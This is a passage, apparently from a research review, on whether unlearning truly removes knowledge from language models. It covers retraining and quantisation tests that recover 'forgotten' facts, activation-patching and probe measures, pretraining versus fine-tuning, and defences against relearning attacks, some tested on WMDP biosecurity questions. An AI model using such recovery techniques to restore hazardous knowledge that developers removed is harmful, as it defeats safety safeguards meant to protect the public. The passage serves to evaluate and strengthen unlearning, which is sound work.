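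This finding rests on one dataset, and in an earlier version of the experiment, retraining did recover the forgotten information. A few names in that version appeared more than once with different birthdays. After a reviewer asked about duplicate names, Deeb and Roger replaced them, and most of the recovery disappeared.

They also checked whether the test would work on a model that hides only some facts of a given kind. They taught a model the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then did the unlearning in the second half, so the first half still held all the birthdays. Accuracy fell to 35 per cent on the birthdays to be forgotten and stayed at 82 per cent on other birthdays. Retraining on $T$ quickly brought accuracy on the hidden birthdays back to 83 per cent. The test therefore detected facts that the researchers knew were present, although a model built this way may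 not resemble one that hides facts after ordinary unlearning.

A failed recovery does not prove that the knowledge was removed. As Deeb and Roger acknowledge, if a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, retraining on the facts in $T$ might leave those in $V$ hidden. The test also requires independent facts, so it cannot show whether a model has lost a skill such as programming, which does not divide into independent parts.

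### Recovery from harmless text

Retraining on $T$ is a case of benign relearning, in which forgotten knowledge returns after training on data that do not contain it. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes an early example from Shengyuan Hu and colleagues, who made a model forget a passage from *Harry Potter and the Order of the Phoenix*. They then trained it on short character descriptions written by another language model. The descriptions gave only general facts, such as Harry's date of birth, but the model reproduced the forgotten passage.

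The natural explanation is that text on the same subject revives the memory. BLUR, a later benchmark from Hu's group, seemed to confirm this. It retrains models on texts with three levels of relevance, which for the Harry Potter task are descriptions of Harry, general writing about wizards, and meaningless filler. Recovery was strongest with the most relevant texts.

Yoon and colleagues noticed that the three sets also differed in size, so one pass over a larger set gave a model more updates. When they gave every set the same number of updates and recorded the best score during training, most of the difference in scores disappeared. On the Harry Potter task, with Llama-2-7B (7 billion parameters), filler text did about as well as descriptions of Harry. These scores use ROUGE-L, which can rise when a damaged model starts writing ordinary sentences again, so they are weak evidence that the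 model recovered facts.

A second experiment avoids this weakness by counting only exact names. Yoon and colleagues made Llama-2-7B-chat forget ten of TOFU's fictitious authors, then tested it with questions that gave an author's place and date of birth and asked for the full name. They compared two sets of retraining data. One had other questions about the same authors, such as where a named author was born. The other had full-name questions worded like those in the test, but about different authors.

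To measure how similar two sentences are in form, they used

$$\mathrm{Sim}(s_1, s_2) = 1 - \frac{d(s_1,s_2)}{\max(|s_1|,|s_2|)},$$

where $d$ is the smallest number of single-character changes that turns one sentence into the other and $|s|$ is a sentence's length in characters. "Baker" and "maker" differ by one letter in five, so their similarity is 0.8. The questions about other authors had an average similarity of 0.45 to the test questions, and those about the same authors 0.23.

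Retraining on questions about other authors consistently restored more of the forgotten names than retraining on questions about the same authors. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, for example, questions about other authors restored names within a few updates, while questions about the same authors restored none. NPO and SCRUB showed the same pattern. SCRUB, an older method that pushes a model's predictions on the forget set away from the original model's, suppressed the names soonest, but retraining restored them completely.

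Training on questions about other authors restored the forgotten names more often than training on questions about the authors in the forget set. The questions about other authors contain none of these names, so the restored names can only have come from the weights. The questions about the forget-set authors do contain the names, so they are hardly benign by the usual definition. However, the forget set covers only ten authors, so the success rates depend on few names.

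Yoon and colleagues explain the effect by dividing each answer into a template, such as "The full name of the author is", and the name. During unlearning, the template's probability fell faster than the name's. Retraining on questions of the same form makes the template likely again, and the name then returns because unlearning had suppressed it less. The same mechanism may contribute to the recovery that Deeb and Roger observed, since the questions in $T$ and $V$ always shared a format. Yoon and colleagues' explanation also suggests that varying the wording of the forget set should help make forgetting last.

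### When relearning fails

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, use relearning to distinguish temporary from permanent damage. They call forgetting reversible if brief retraining brings accuracy on the forget set back almost to its original level, and catastrophic if unlearning also causes a large drop in accuracy on the retain set. Developers want forgetting that is irreversible but not catastrophic.

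In one set of experiments, Xu and colleagues used gradient ascent to try to make Yi-6B (6 billion parameters) forget scientific abstracts and computer code. They processed 100 removal requests one after another, using small, medium or large updates, then briefly retrained the model on all the text it was meant to forget. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The last two columns show how far the model's average activations had moved from those of the original model, measured in each layer along the two directions in which the original activations varied most.

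| Updates | Forget set: unlearned | Forget set: relearned | Retain set: unlearned | Retain set: relearned | Shift: unlearned | Shift: relearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 78.9 | – | 65.5 | – | 0 | – |
| Small | 16.8 | 80.8 | 14.4 | 65.2 | 9.6 | 2.1 |
| Medium | 9.1 | 80.0 | 6.2 | 65.0 | 11.5 | 1.4 |
| Large | 0.0 | 2.1 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 133.2 | 104.6 |

After unlearning, all three models seem ruined, and their accuracy gives little indication of which ones will recover. The shift in activations is a better indicator, since it is more than ten times as large in the model that did not recover as in the two that did.

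Recovery on the forget set is weak evidence of hidden knowledge here, because the model was retrained on the same text. With small and medium updates, accuracy on the forget set rose slightly above its original level, which suggests some new learning. Recovery on the retain set is stronger evidence, because none of that set was in the retraining data. With medium updates, accuracy on it rose from 6.2 to 65.0 per cent, so the model must have kept what it needed for those predictions while it appeared to have lost nearly everything.

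Xu and colleagues also tried to restore collapsed models with adversarial prompts, worked examples and lower-precision weights. None of these methods worked, even on models that relearning later restored, so a developer who relied on them would have mistaken a temporary collapse for a permanent one.

They found one apparent case of irreversible forgetting without a general collapse, using gradient difference with WAGLE, a technique that restricts training to the most influential weights. Accuracy on the forget set fell from 78.9 to 37.8 per cent, and retraining on half of the retain set raised it only to 46.9. With larger updates it fell to 27.8, and retraining on unrelated text raised it only to 31.5. The models also lost 9.6 and 14.1 points, respectively, on the retain set. Qwen3-8B-Base and Llama-3-8B behaved similarly when Xu and colleagues retrained them on unrelated text.

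They call these cases only "seemingly irreversible". In their main experiments, where the retraining data could include forgotten text, retraining on a tenth of the forget set was enough to restore performance. A stronger test might therefore have restored it here too, but retraining on the forget set would again have made it hard to tell hidden knowledge from new learning.

### Looking inside the model

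Researchers can also look for a fact in a model's activations without retraining the model. Xu and colleagues used several measures to do this, including centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two models arrange the same inputs relative to one another. CKA is a poor guide to what a model has forgotten. In *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, Lee, Kim and Jo (2026) extended the tests from *OpenUnlearning* to compare 20 measures on 150 unlearned versions of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct (1 billion parameters). CKA came last, with an overall score of 0.05 out of 1. They did not test the shift in average activations.

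Lee and colleagues propose a more direct measure, the Unlearning Depth Score. They run the unlearned model on a forgotten fact, copy its activations at one layer into the original model, and let that model finish the computation. If the original model still gives the right answer, the copied activations must carry the information needed to produce it. They repeat the test with activations from the retrained reference, which serves as the standard for complete forgetting.

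For layer $l$, let $\Delta^{\mathrm{ret}}_l$ be the drop in the answer's average log-probability per token when the activations come from the retrained reference, and $\Delta^{\mathrm{unl}}_l$ the drop when they come from the unlearned model. The share of the knowledge erased at that layer is

$$e_l = \min\!\left(1, \max\!\left(0, \frac{\Delta^{\mathrm{unl}}_l}{\Delta^{\mathrm{ret}}_l}\right)\right).$$

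If the reference's activations lower the log-probability by 2.0 and the unlearned model's activations lower it by 0.5, the share is a quarter. The final score averages these shares, giving more weight to layers where the reference causes a larger drop and leaving out layers where the drop is negligible.

This score ranked first in the comparison, at 0.95 overall. Extraction strength, which needs only the model's outputs, reached 0.88. The new score also behaved as expected at 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. When Lee and colleagues applied it to models that had never seen half of the forget set, it was between 0.46 and 0.50. Its main drawback is that it needs a retrained reference. It could also miss information that unlearning has put into a form the original model can't decode.

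A probe is a simpler tool, a small classifier trained to predict some property from a model's activations. A linear probe can use only a weighted sum of those activations. *Suppression is not Deletion* (2026) applies linear probes to code-writing models with about 7 billion parameters. In its benchmark, CodeUnlearn-Bench, the models were supposed to forget old functions that software library developers had replaced with new ones. After each of four unlearning methods, the probes could tell old usage from current usage as well as they could in the original model. A small amount of recovery training also made the models write the outdated code again, in two model families and with two libraries.

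A successful probe shows that the activations distinguish old from new, but not that the model can still write the old code. The recovery training shows that it can, though this is strong evidence of hidden knowledge only if the training examples don't teach the old functions themselves. A failed probe is weak evidence that the knowledge is gone. Deeb and Roger note that probes on models trained with RMU fail to reach high accuracy, even though adversarial prompts can still extract the knowledge.

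Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, tried to find out which part of the model unlearning changes. They build on the idea that feed-forward layers work like lookup tables. The output of such a layer is a weighted sum,

$$M = \sum_i m_i v_i,$$

in which the value vectors $v_i$ are fixed parts of the weights and are thought to store facts. The coefficients $m_i$ depend on the input and determine how much each vector contributes. Unlearning could change the stored vectors, or it could leave them alone and change the coefficients, so that the model no longer retrieves them.

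Hong and colleagues made Llama-2-7B-chat and OLMo-7B each forget ten well-known subjects, using gradient difference and a form of preference training. They then put individual components back to their original state and measured the recovery as

$$1 - \frac{\text{distance from the original model's outputs after restoring}}{\text{distance before restoring}}.$$

A score of 1 means the outputs match the original model's again. Restoring the value vectors had almost no effect, with scores below 0.001. Restoring the coefficients in the last two or three layers raised the score to 0.8 or more, and restoring coefficients and attention outputs together raised it above 0.9.

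The near-zero score alone would not show that the stored vectors were intact, because repairing a vector makes no difference if the coefficients no longer select it. The scores above 0.9 are better evidence, since the model reached them with the value vectors it had after unlearning. But the restored coefficients and attention outputs came from the original model's activations, which may carry part of the answer. The experiment therefore shows that unlearning mainly changed retrieval, but not that someone with only the unlearned model could recover the facts.

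*The Geometry of Ignorance* (Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues, 2026) looks for signs of hidden knowledge without using the original model or a retrained one. It compares a model's activations on a question that names its subject with those on an anonymous version of the same question. For a familiar subject such as Harry Potter, the differences point in similar directions from one question to the next, but for TOFU's invented authors, which the models had never seen, the directions are scattered. This held in all ten models tested, which had 7 to 14 billion parameters.

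The pattern was less useful after unlearning. In three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, greater scatter correlated with less recovery (about −0.5) when the prompt contained worked examples. In other recovery tests, the direction of the relationship varied. Peleg and colleagues also note that there is no true oracle for what a model knows, because pretraining a model without any mention of the subject is too expensive.

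### Storing the weights less precisely

Quantisation only rounds the weights and adds no knowledge, so if a forgotten text returns afterwards, the unrounded weights must have contained it.

*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested this on the two MUSE tasks, using 7-billion-parameter models. With unlearning methods that include a retain term, the models kept an average of 21 per cent of the knowledge they were meant to forget. After quantisation to 4 bits, they had 83 per cent. The table shows scores out of 100 for two of these methods on the news articles.

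| Model | Reproduction of articles: full precision | Reproduction: 4-bit | Target knowledge: full precision | Target knowledge: 4-bit | Retained knowledge: full precision | Retained knowledge: 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.4 | 34.2 | 63.9 | 54.4 | 55.2 | 48.2 |
| Gradient difference | 0.0 | 25.0 | 28.9 | 50.1 | 34.2 | 47.7 |
| NPO with retain training | 0.3 | 33.2 | 46.1 | 51.4 | 38.6 | 48.2 |
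| Retrained reference | 20.8 | 18.5 | 33.1 | 36.0 | 55.0 | 46.5 |

Quantising to 4 bits largely reversed the unlearning, although it lowered the original model's score for reproducing the articles by about two fifths and its other two scores by less. After NPO, the 4-bit model reproduced the articles almost as well as the 4-bit original. It also regained knowledge that the unlearning should have left intact. At 8 bits, the results hardly differed from those at full precision. Models unlearned with plain gradient ascent still scored zero after quantisation, but they had also lost all their other knowledge.

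Zhang and colleagues explain the difference by the size of the rounding steps. With $N$ bits, the step is

$$s = \frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}},$$

where $\max|w|$ is the largest weight in the group. If that weight is 200, the step is 25 with 4 bits and about 1.6 with 8 bits. Suppose unlearning changes a weight from 30 to 33. With 4 bits, both values round to 25 and the change vanishes. With 8 bits, they round to 29.7 and 32.8, so most of it survives. Methods that protect general competence change the weights very little, and rounding can therefore turn the unlearned model back into something close to the original. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) gives the same account. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) instead blames sharp directions specific to the forget set, which make forgetting sensitive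 to small disturbances of the weights.

However, the rounding argument is incomplete, because even a tiny change can push a weight across a nearby rounding boundary. If the rounding step is 25 and every weight rises by 3, about 12 per cent of evenly spread weights cross a boundary and jump by 25, so the average change is still 3. Across millions of weights, a small update should therefore survive coarse rounding, with some added noise.

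Yuan and Yuan (2026), in *BFloat16 Writeback Freezing Makes LLM Unlearning Fragile to Wide-Gap Four-Bit Quantization*, trace much of the problem to an earlier rounding error in the unlearning software. On a single GPU, five of the seven public code repositories they examined default to storing the weights in a 16-bit format called bfloat16 and rounding to the nearest value that format can represent after every update. These include *OpenUnlearning* and the code that Zhang and colleagues used.

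In this format, larger numbers are spaced further apart. Near 0.02 the gaps are about 0.00012 wide, so an update of 0.00001 rounds back to the old value, however often the software repeats it. Near 0.001 the gaps are about 0.000008 wide, and the same update takes effect. In the two most widely used programs, between 83 and 95 per cent of the weights did not change during unlearning. The changes were concentrated in weights close to zero, which many 4-bit formats round to zero both before and after unlearning.

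Yuan and Yuan then repeated the news experiment with Llama-2-7B and changed only the rounding. The software rounded up or down at random, with probabilities that made the result correct on average, instead of always choosing the nearest number. After quantisation to one 4-bit format, the score for reproducing the articles was 0.09, compared with 30.2 with nearest rounding. With another format, it was 0.21, compared with 19.0. Each figure is an average of three runs.

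By the end of training, the models with corrected rounding had forgotten too much, so stronger unlearning could explain part of this difference. Yuan and Yuan therefore also compared the models earlier in training, when membership inference results were closer to those of the retrained reference. At that point, quantisation raised the reproduction score by 24.9 points with ordinary rounding and by 2.1 points with corrected rounding.

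The correction doesn't make the original finding wrong, because the models Zhang and colleagues tested did still contain the articles. But the return of forgotten text at 4 bits seems to be largely a product of the software rather than an unavoidable result of making small changes to a model. If the text doesn't return, that is also only weak evidence that it was removed. Even with ordinary rounding, quantisation in Yuan and Yuan's main experiment brought back the wording of the articles but hardly changed the score on questions about their contents (49.4 before, 48.4 after). The unlearned model could already answer many of those questions at full precision.

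## Whether facts learned in fine-tuning are easier to remove

Deeb and Roger could bring back most of the facts that a model had learned in pretraining, but few of the invented birthdays it had learned in fine-tuning. If that difference is general, much of the evidence on unlearning may not apply to knowledge from pretraining, which is often what a developer wants to remove from an ordinary model. TOFU, LUME and MUSE all use models that learned most of the target material in fine-tuning, shortly before the unlearning began.

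### Real facts with and without extra training

Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Unlearning*, introduce DUET, a benchmark of 28,600 questions about real facts. They kept only facts that Llama-3.1-8B (8 billion parameters) could already state more or less correctly. They graded each fact's popularity by counting the Wikipedia pages linked to its subject and its answer. The fact that Warsaw is the capital of Poland scores 2,435, while the drug class of viltolarsen scores 47.

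They then made a second version of the model by fine-tuning it on all 28,600 facts with LoRA. They tried to remove either the 482 rarest or the 482 most popular facts about cities from each version, again with LoRA, and checked whether 500 other facts were lost. A second language model judged whether the answers were correct. The table gives the scores before and after NPO, which used the same learning rate throughout.

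| Facts to forget | Fine-tuned on DUET | Forget set: ROUGE-L | Retain set: ROUGE-L | Forget set: judged accuracy | Retain set: judged accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | No | 0.691 → 0.450 | 0.871 → 0.790 | 0.584 → 0.349 | 0.839 → 0.745 |
| Rare | Yes | 0.987 → 0.428 | 0.990 → 0.944 | 0.773 → 0.521 | 0.862 → 0.828 |
| Popular | No | 0.766 → 0.922 | 0.871 → 0.888 | 0.915 → 0.793 | 0.839 → 0.823 |
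| Popular | Yes | 0.935 → 0.364 | 0.990 → 0.849 | 0.862 → 0.276 | 0.862 → 0.683 |

Prior fine-tuning made rare facts much easier to forget as measured by ROUGE-L, but not as measured by judged accuracy. The fine-tuned model's ROUGE-L score fell more than twice as far, but judged accuracy fell by about the same amount in both versions (0.25 and 0.23), and the fine-tuned model still answered about half of the questions correctly. Fine-tuning had taught it the exact wording of the answers, and much of the drop in ROUGE-L seems to be the loss of that wording. The fine-tuned model also lost less of what it should have kept, but this is less impressive because its fine-tuning data included the 500 retained facts.

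For popular facts, unlearning in the model without fine-tuning raised ROUGE-L on the forget set from 0.766 to 0.922 but lowered judged accuracy from 0.915 to 0.793. Gradient ascent and gradient difference also raised ROUGE-L and lowered accuracy. Borisiuk and colleagues suggest that the unlearning acted as further training on familiar material, which they call unintended relearning. But a model that had relearned the facts should have answered more questions correctly, and this one had few left to relearn, since it answered over 90 per cent of the questions correctly before unlearning.

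A change in answer style would explain the numbers better. Suppose the reference answer is "France" and the model outputs "The country of Cayenne is France". A version of ROUGE-L that penalises extra words scores this at about 0.29, although the answer is right. If unlearning makes the model reply with only a name, its score can rise even while it gets more names wrong.

Unlearning can also differ in strength at the same learning rate. When NPO was applied to popular facts, the average cosine similarity between activations before and after unlearning was 0.996 in the model without prior fine-tuning and 0.967 in the model with it. The first model hardly changed, so part of the contrast may be that the same settings had less effect on it.

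DUET tests whether fine-tuning a model on facts it already learned in pretraining makes them easier to remove. For rare facts, the extra training mostly does not help, as measured by judged accuracy. Because all the facts were in the model before fine-tuning, DUET does not compare facts learned in pretraining with facts first learned in fine-tuning.

### Popular facts

In the fine-tuned Llama model, forgetting popular facts did more damage than forgetting rare ones. ROUGE-L on the retain set fell by 0.14 with NPO and 0.26 with gradient ascent for popular facts, compared with 0.05 and 0.06 for rare facts. But the model had also forgotten far more of the popular facts, so the larger loss may come from stronger forgetting rather than from popularity.

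After fine-tuning and NPO, Gemma-7B's judged accuracy fell from 0.907 to 0.887 on popular facts and from 0.770 to 0.318 on rare ones. Borisiuk and colleagues conclude that popular facts are harder to erase. The Gemma result supports this, but the result for the fine-tuned Llama model at this learning rate suggests the opposite.

Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025), in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, isolate the effect of frequency more cleanly. They trained four GPT-2 models, with 20 to 210 million parameters, from scratch on 10,000 invented biographies, showing the models some people ten times as often as others. They then used gradient ascent on questions about one attribute, such as a person's employer.

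In the 20-million-parameter model, ROUGE-L on those questions fell below 0.20 for frequent and infrequent people alike. When the model had to complete a biography instead, it kept about 20 points more for the frequent people than for the infrequent ones. The same gap appeared at all four model sizes, and larger models kept more of the biographies but did just as badly on the questions. Models trained to answer "I don't know" still scored 98 per cent or above on completing the biographies.

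Krishnan and colleagues also tested OLMo-7B (7 billion parameters), whose pretraining data are public. They counted how often the two halves of a fact, such as a country and its capital, appeared close together in those data. For a similar loss of utility, the model forgot frequent facts less completely than infrequent ones. Sometimes it stopped producing a frequent fact but still performed at 99 per cent or more of its original level when asked whether the fact was true or false. Frequent real facts may differ from infrequent ones in other ways, but the invented biographies differed only in how often the model saw them.

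### How the fine-tuning was done

Borisiuk and colleagues also fine-tuned all the weights of the Llama model instead of using LoRA, though they still used LoRA for unlearning. At the same learning rate as before, NPO had almost no effect. ROUGE-L on the popular city facts was still 0.997 after unlearning, compared with 0.364 for the model fine-tuned with LoRA. Doubling the learning rate was enough to lower the score to 0.214.

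One possible reason is that a LoRA update can largely cancel an earlier LoRA update, whereas full fine-tuning can change the weights in more directions than a small added matrix can reverse. On a set of facts from many subjects, however, the fully fine-tuned model no longer resisted unlearning. Its ROUGE-L on the forget set fell to 0.144 or less with every method, which Borisiuk and colleagues describe as near-complete degradation of the output. Unlearning can therefore have very different effects on facts learned in fine-tuning.

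How the training text presents a fact also affects how easily it can be removed. In *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) fine-tuned Gemma2-2B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B on facts about invented people. The models saw the same facts in one of three forms: a single sentence, several paraphrases, or part of a longer passage about the person. The researchers then applied two unlearning methods, gradient ascent and task vectors. A task vector is the change in a model's weights after further training on the forget set, and subtracting it is meant to remove the knowledge.

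They increased the unlearning strength in steps and plotted the share of knowledge left on the retained facts against the share left on the target facts. The area under this curve measures selectivity. It is 0.5 if both shares fall at the same rate, and 1 if the target share reaches zero before the retained share starts to fall.

Models trained on paraphrases did at least as well as those trained on single sentences in 44 of 48 comparisons. Half of these comparisons used scores that did not adjust for the models' initial knowledge, which was greater in the paraphrase-trained models. With that adjustment, the average gain in area was only about 0.03. The gain was largest in the 2-billion-parameter model, at about 0.06, and close to 0.01 in the two larger Llama models on the same data.

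Mixing facts to forget and facts to keep in one passage had a clearer effect. For example, a passage might give a man's birthplace, his job as a pilot and the names of his children, when the model should forget only that he is Reid's father. On such passages, most areas were close to 0.5, so the models lost the facts they should have kept about as fast as those they should have forgotten. Weak learning cannot explain the failure, because these models knew the facts about as well as models trained on single sentences did.

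Two changes made forgetting more selective. When Wu and colleagues made the models forget everything about 12 people, instead of scattered facts about many, the area rose by 0.02 to 0.13. When they again targeted scattered facts but wrote each passage with one fact per sentence, it rose by 0.09 to 0.14. They recommend writing fine-tuning data this way when a developer can guess what people may later want removed. This advice is hard to apply to pretraining, where most text comes from other people's web pages, and Wu and colleagues did not test their findings there.

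### Direct comparisons with pretraining

The most direct comparisons come from vision-language models. Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, paired real faces with invented people, and real landmarks with fictitious ones. They fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B on the invented halves, then used NPO with the same settings to unlearn each half. Performance on the invented people and places dropped sharply in the first pass over the data, while performance on the real ones declined much more slowly. Both the fine-tuning and the unlearning used LoRA, which may have made the invented facts especially easy to undo.

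The gap was smaller when averaged over eight methods. Chew and colleagues attribute this to methods that either caused almost no forgetting or ruined the model, since both outcomes leave little room for a difference.

They also offer a proof that forgetting pretrained knowledge must cost something. Let $\gamma$ be the drop required in the model's score on the target knowledge, and $K$ the most that this score can change per unit of movement in the weights. The weights must then move by at least $\gamma/K$. Chew and colleagues assume that a movement of length $d$ can improve other knowledge by at most $\varepsilon_0 d$ and always carries a penalty of at least $\mu d^2/2$. The loss of other knowledge is therefore at least

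$$\frac{\mu\gamma^2}{2K^2} - \frac{\varepsilon_0\gamma}{K},$$

which is positive if $\varepsilon_0$ is small enough. For fine-tuned knowledge the minimum cost is zero, because the developer can return to the weights from before fine-tuning.

The argument assumes most of its conclusion. The penalty applies to movement in every direction, so no fact can be removed harmlessly, and Chew and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption. The zero penalty for fine-tuned knowledge is also measured only against the model before fine-tuning. On TOFU, returning to that model would erase what it learned about every author, including those it should keep.

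An earlier comparison, *PULSE* (Kawakami, Egashira and colleagues, 2025), found a much larger difference in LLaVA-1.5-13B, which at 13 billion parameters is too large to count as a small model. Making the model forget 50 invented people lowered its score on a general test of image understanding by at most about 10 per cent, while making it forget 20 celebrities lowered the score by over 90 per cent.

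They mention LoRA for the invented people but not for the celebrities, so the two experiments may have trained different weights, which could greatly affect the results. In another of their tests, gradient ascent reduced the general score from 75.1 to 71.1 when it updated both the language model and the layer connecting it to the image encoder, but to 48.8 when it updated only the language model.

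Real people differ from invented ones in fame and in how much else a model knows about them, so neither comparison isolates the effect of when the model learned the facts. Isolating it requires a model that learned invented facts in pretraining. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters from scratch on data containing artificial biographies, some inserted once and some up to 256 times. They also trained matching models without the insertions, and these models can serve as retrained references.

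Hu and colleagues compared unlearning methods on the 8-billion-parameter Hubble model. Before unlearning, the model completed the target biographies perfectly, with a ROUGE-L of 1.000, while the reference scored 0.119. Gradient difference and NPO, both with retain terms, reduced the score only to 0.988 and 0.964. On TOFU, where they used Llama models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, the same methods left the correct answers with average probabilities of 0.000 and 0.294. The measures and models differ, so the size of the gap means little, but the two methods had a strong effect on TOFU and almost none on the biographies.

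However, unlearning methods can still reduce a model's recall of pretrained facts. Gradient ascent lowered the Hubble score to 0.394, and SHRED, Hu and colleagues' own method, lowered it to 0.113. MMLU stayed near its starting value of 0.501 in both cases. The Hubble score measures only whether the model reproduces the biographies, not whether its weights still hold them.

Hubble also suggests why pretrained facts might be harder to remove. Wei and colleagues inserted the artificial texts into the training of 1-billion-parameter models during only part of the run. By the end, the models had not memorised texts inserted only in the first quarter, and they had memorised texts from the last quarter better than texts spread across the whole run. A fact from early pretraining that a model still knows at the end has therefore probably appeared repeatedly. Facts from fine-tuning are recent, and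 the model has not trained for long on other material since learning them.

### The idea of a thin layer

Deeb and Roger suspected that fine-tuning changes a model only superficially. The best-known evidence for this comes from Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023). In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, they argue that fine-tuning usually leaves a model's abilities in place and adds a "wrapper", a small change that alters how the model uses them.

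In one experiment, a small model learned to count letters in a string during pretraining and was then fine-tuned to count one particular letter, b. In some of the fine-tuning data, each string had exactly one more b than a, so the model could get the right answer by counting the a's and adding one. Fine-tuning made it worse at counting a's, but removing 5 to 15 neurons improved its accuracy again, so the old ability was still there.

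In a second experiment, Jain and colleagues fine-tuned models that wrote short children's stories to stop writing plot twists, then briefly trained them to write twists again. After 30 steps of this retraining, between 44 and 88 per cent of their stories had a twist, compared with 31 per cent for a model that had never seen twists in pretraining. Most of the fine-tuned models had therefore kept an advantage.

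If this picture also holds for facts, a fact stored only in the added layer should be easy to remove. A pretrained fact should remain after unlearning, because unlearning is a kind of fine-tuning and would only add another layer. Deeb and Roger's results fit both expectations, and the faster collapse of facts about invented people and landmarks fits the first.

On the rare facts in DUET, unlearning also seems to have mainly removed what fine-tuning had added. Fine-tuning raised judged accuracy from 0.584 to 0.773, and NPO then lowered it to 0.521, slightly below where it began. On the popular facts, accuracy fell to 0.276, far below the 0.915 the model had scored before any fine-tuning. Unlearning may have damaged this older knowledge or merely suppressed it, and only a retraining test like Deeb and Roger's could help tell which.

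An example from Hu and colleagues' TOFU experiments also hints that fine-tuning can suppress a fact without removing it. A model fine-tuned on the fictitious authors gave the wrong author for the novel *Train to Pakistan*, but correctly answered Khushwant Singh after unlearning with SHRED. SHRED trains only on the forget set, which cannot have supplied the name, so the name must still have been in the model after fine-tuning. Such cases seem to be uncommon, since ROUGE-L on questions about real authors was 0.91 before unlearning and 0.92 afterwards.

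Other results don't fit the idea that fine-tuning always adds only a thin layer. Facts learned through full fine-tuning resisted a level of unlearning that worked on facts learned through LoRA. Jain and colleagues found that a higher learning rate in fine-tuning could change the underlying computation. The mixed passages in Wu and colleagues' experiments resisted selective forgetting even though the models had learned them only in fine-tuning. A developer may be able to remove everything that fine-tuning added and still be unable to remove one fact on its own. Jain and colleagues studied skills in very small models, so their experiments make the thin-layer idea plausible for facts in models of 1 to 8 billion parameters but don't prove it.

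### Reading TOFU scores

TOFU has most of the features that make forgetting easier. The model learned the facts last, each in its own question and answer, and was trained on all the authors equally often. The task is to forget whole authors, so no passage mixes facts to forget with facts to keep. A good score is fair evidence that a method would also work on private records that entered a model in much the same way, for example when a company fine-tuned it on customer files. For facts learned in pretraining, a good score shows only that the method can work under favourable conditions.

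A poor TOFU score is also an unreliable guide to how a method will perform on pretrained knowledge. RMU does badly on TOFU, yet it lowers accuracy on WMDP's pretrained knowledge with little loss of accuracy on MMLU. Conversely, NPO is one of the stronger methods in several TOFU comparisons, but it came last of nine methods in both models when Chew and colleagues tested real, pretrained knowledge in images and text, even after they had searched for the best settings for each method.

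TOFU's utility score is also hard to interpret because the baseline is a model that fine-tuning has already changed, and unlearning can undo some of those changes. SHRED raised utility from 0.63 to 0.66, although ROUGE-L on the authors to be remembered fell from 0.98 to 0.79. The gain came from questions about real authors and world facts, where the correct answers became several times more probable but ROUGE-L hardly improved or fell slightly. Much of the gain may therefore reflect a return to the model's style of answering before fine-tuning.

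## Methods meant to make forgetting last

In earlier experiments, brief retraining brought back much of what the models seemed to have forgotten, and since 2024 several groups have designed methods to prevent this. Some change a finished model in ways that should be hard to reverse. Others train a new model that never holds the unwanted knowledge, or holds it only in weights that the developer can delete. Changing a finished model takes far less computation, but *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Sree Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026), a review of work up to mid-2026, concluded that none of the three families of methods it covered produces the equivalent of a retrained reference.

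The strength of the evidence that forgetting lasts depends on how hard someone has tried to undo it. A model that does not recover the forgotten material after retraining on 20 texts may recover it after 60.

### Two early defences

RepNoise (2024) adds noise to a model's internal representations of harmful text, so that later training has less information to recover. TAR (tampering attack resistance, 2024) simulates attacks during training and adjusts the weights so that those attacks fail.

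Deeb and Roger applied their test to RepNoise, retraining a model on some facts and then questioning it on others. They used a model supplied by RepNoise's developers, and tried many more learning rates and training lengths than they had for other methods. With the best settings, accuracy on the held-out questions rose as high as it did when they retrained the original model in the same way. They dismissed TAR more briefly, because its developers had already shown that parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which includes LoRA, could defeat it.

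The search over settings matters because a defence may work only against the usual ones. Deeb and Roger expect that a wide enough search would still expose knowledge such methods leave in the weights.

### Weights that tolerate small changes

Forgetting is fragile if a small change to the weights is enough to undo it. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, therefore train the model against the worst small change. The developer lowers the forget loss while an imaginary opponent adds a change $\delta$ to the weights to raise it again:

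$$\min_\theta \Bigl[\,\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2 \le \rho} \ell_f(\theta+\delta) + \lambda\,\ell_r(\theta)\Bigr].$$

The setting $\rho$ limits the length of the opponent's change. Over such a short distance the loss is nearly a straight slope, so the worst change points directly uphill:

$$\delta^* = \rho\,\frac{\nabla \ell_f(\theta)}{\lVert\nabla \ell_f(\theta)\rVert_2}.$$

At each step, the software moves the weights by $\delta^*$, computes the gradient of the forget loss there, and applies that gradient to the weights as they were before the move. To a first approximation, this minimises $\ell_f + \rho\lVert\nabla \ell_f\rVert_2$, so training favours weights where the forget loss is low and flat. The technique is sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which other researchers had developed to help models generalise.

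Fan and colleagues also tried four related techniques. Randomised smoothing averages the loss over random changes to the weights, one penalty acts directly on the slope of the loss and another on its curvature, and weight averaging combines versions of the model from different points in training. The researchers added each technique to NPO with Zephyr-7B (7 billion parameters), then retrained the models on a few texts from the forget set. The table gives accuracy on WMDP's biosecurity questions in per cent. Guessing scores 25, and the original model scores about 64.

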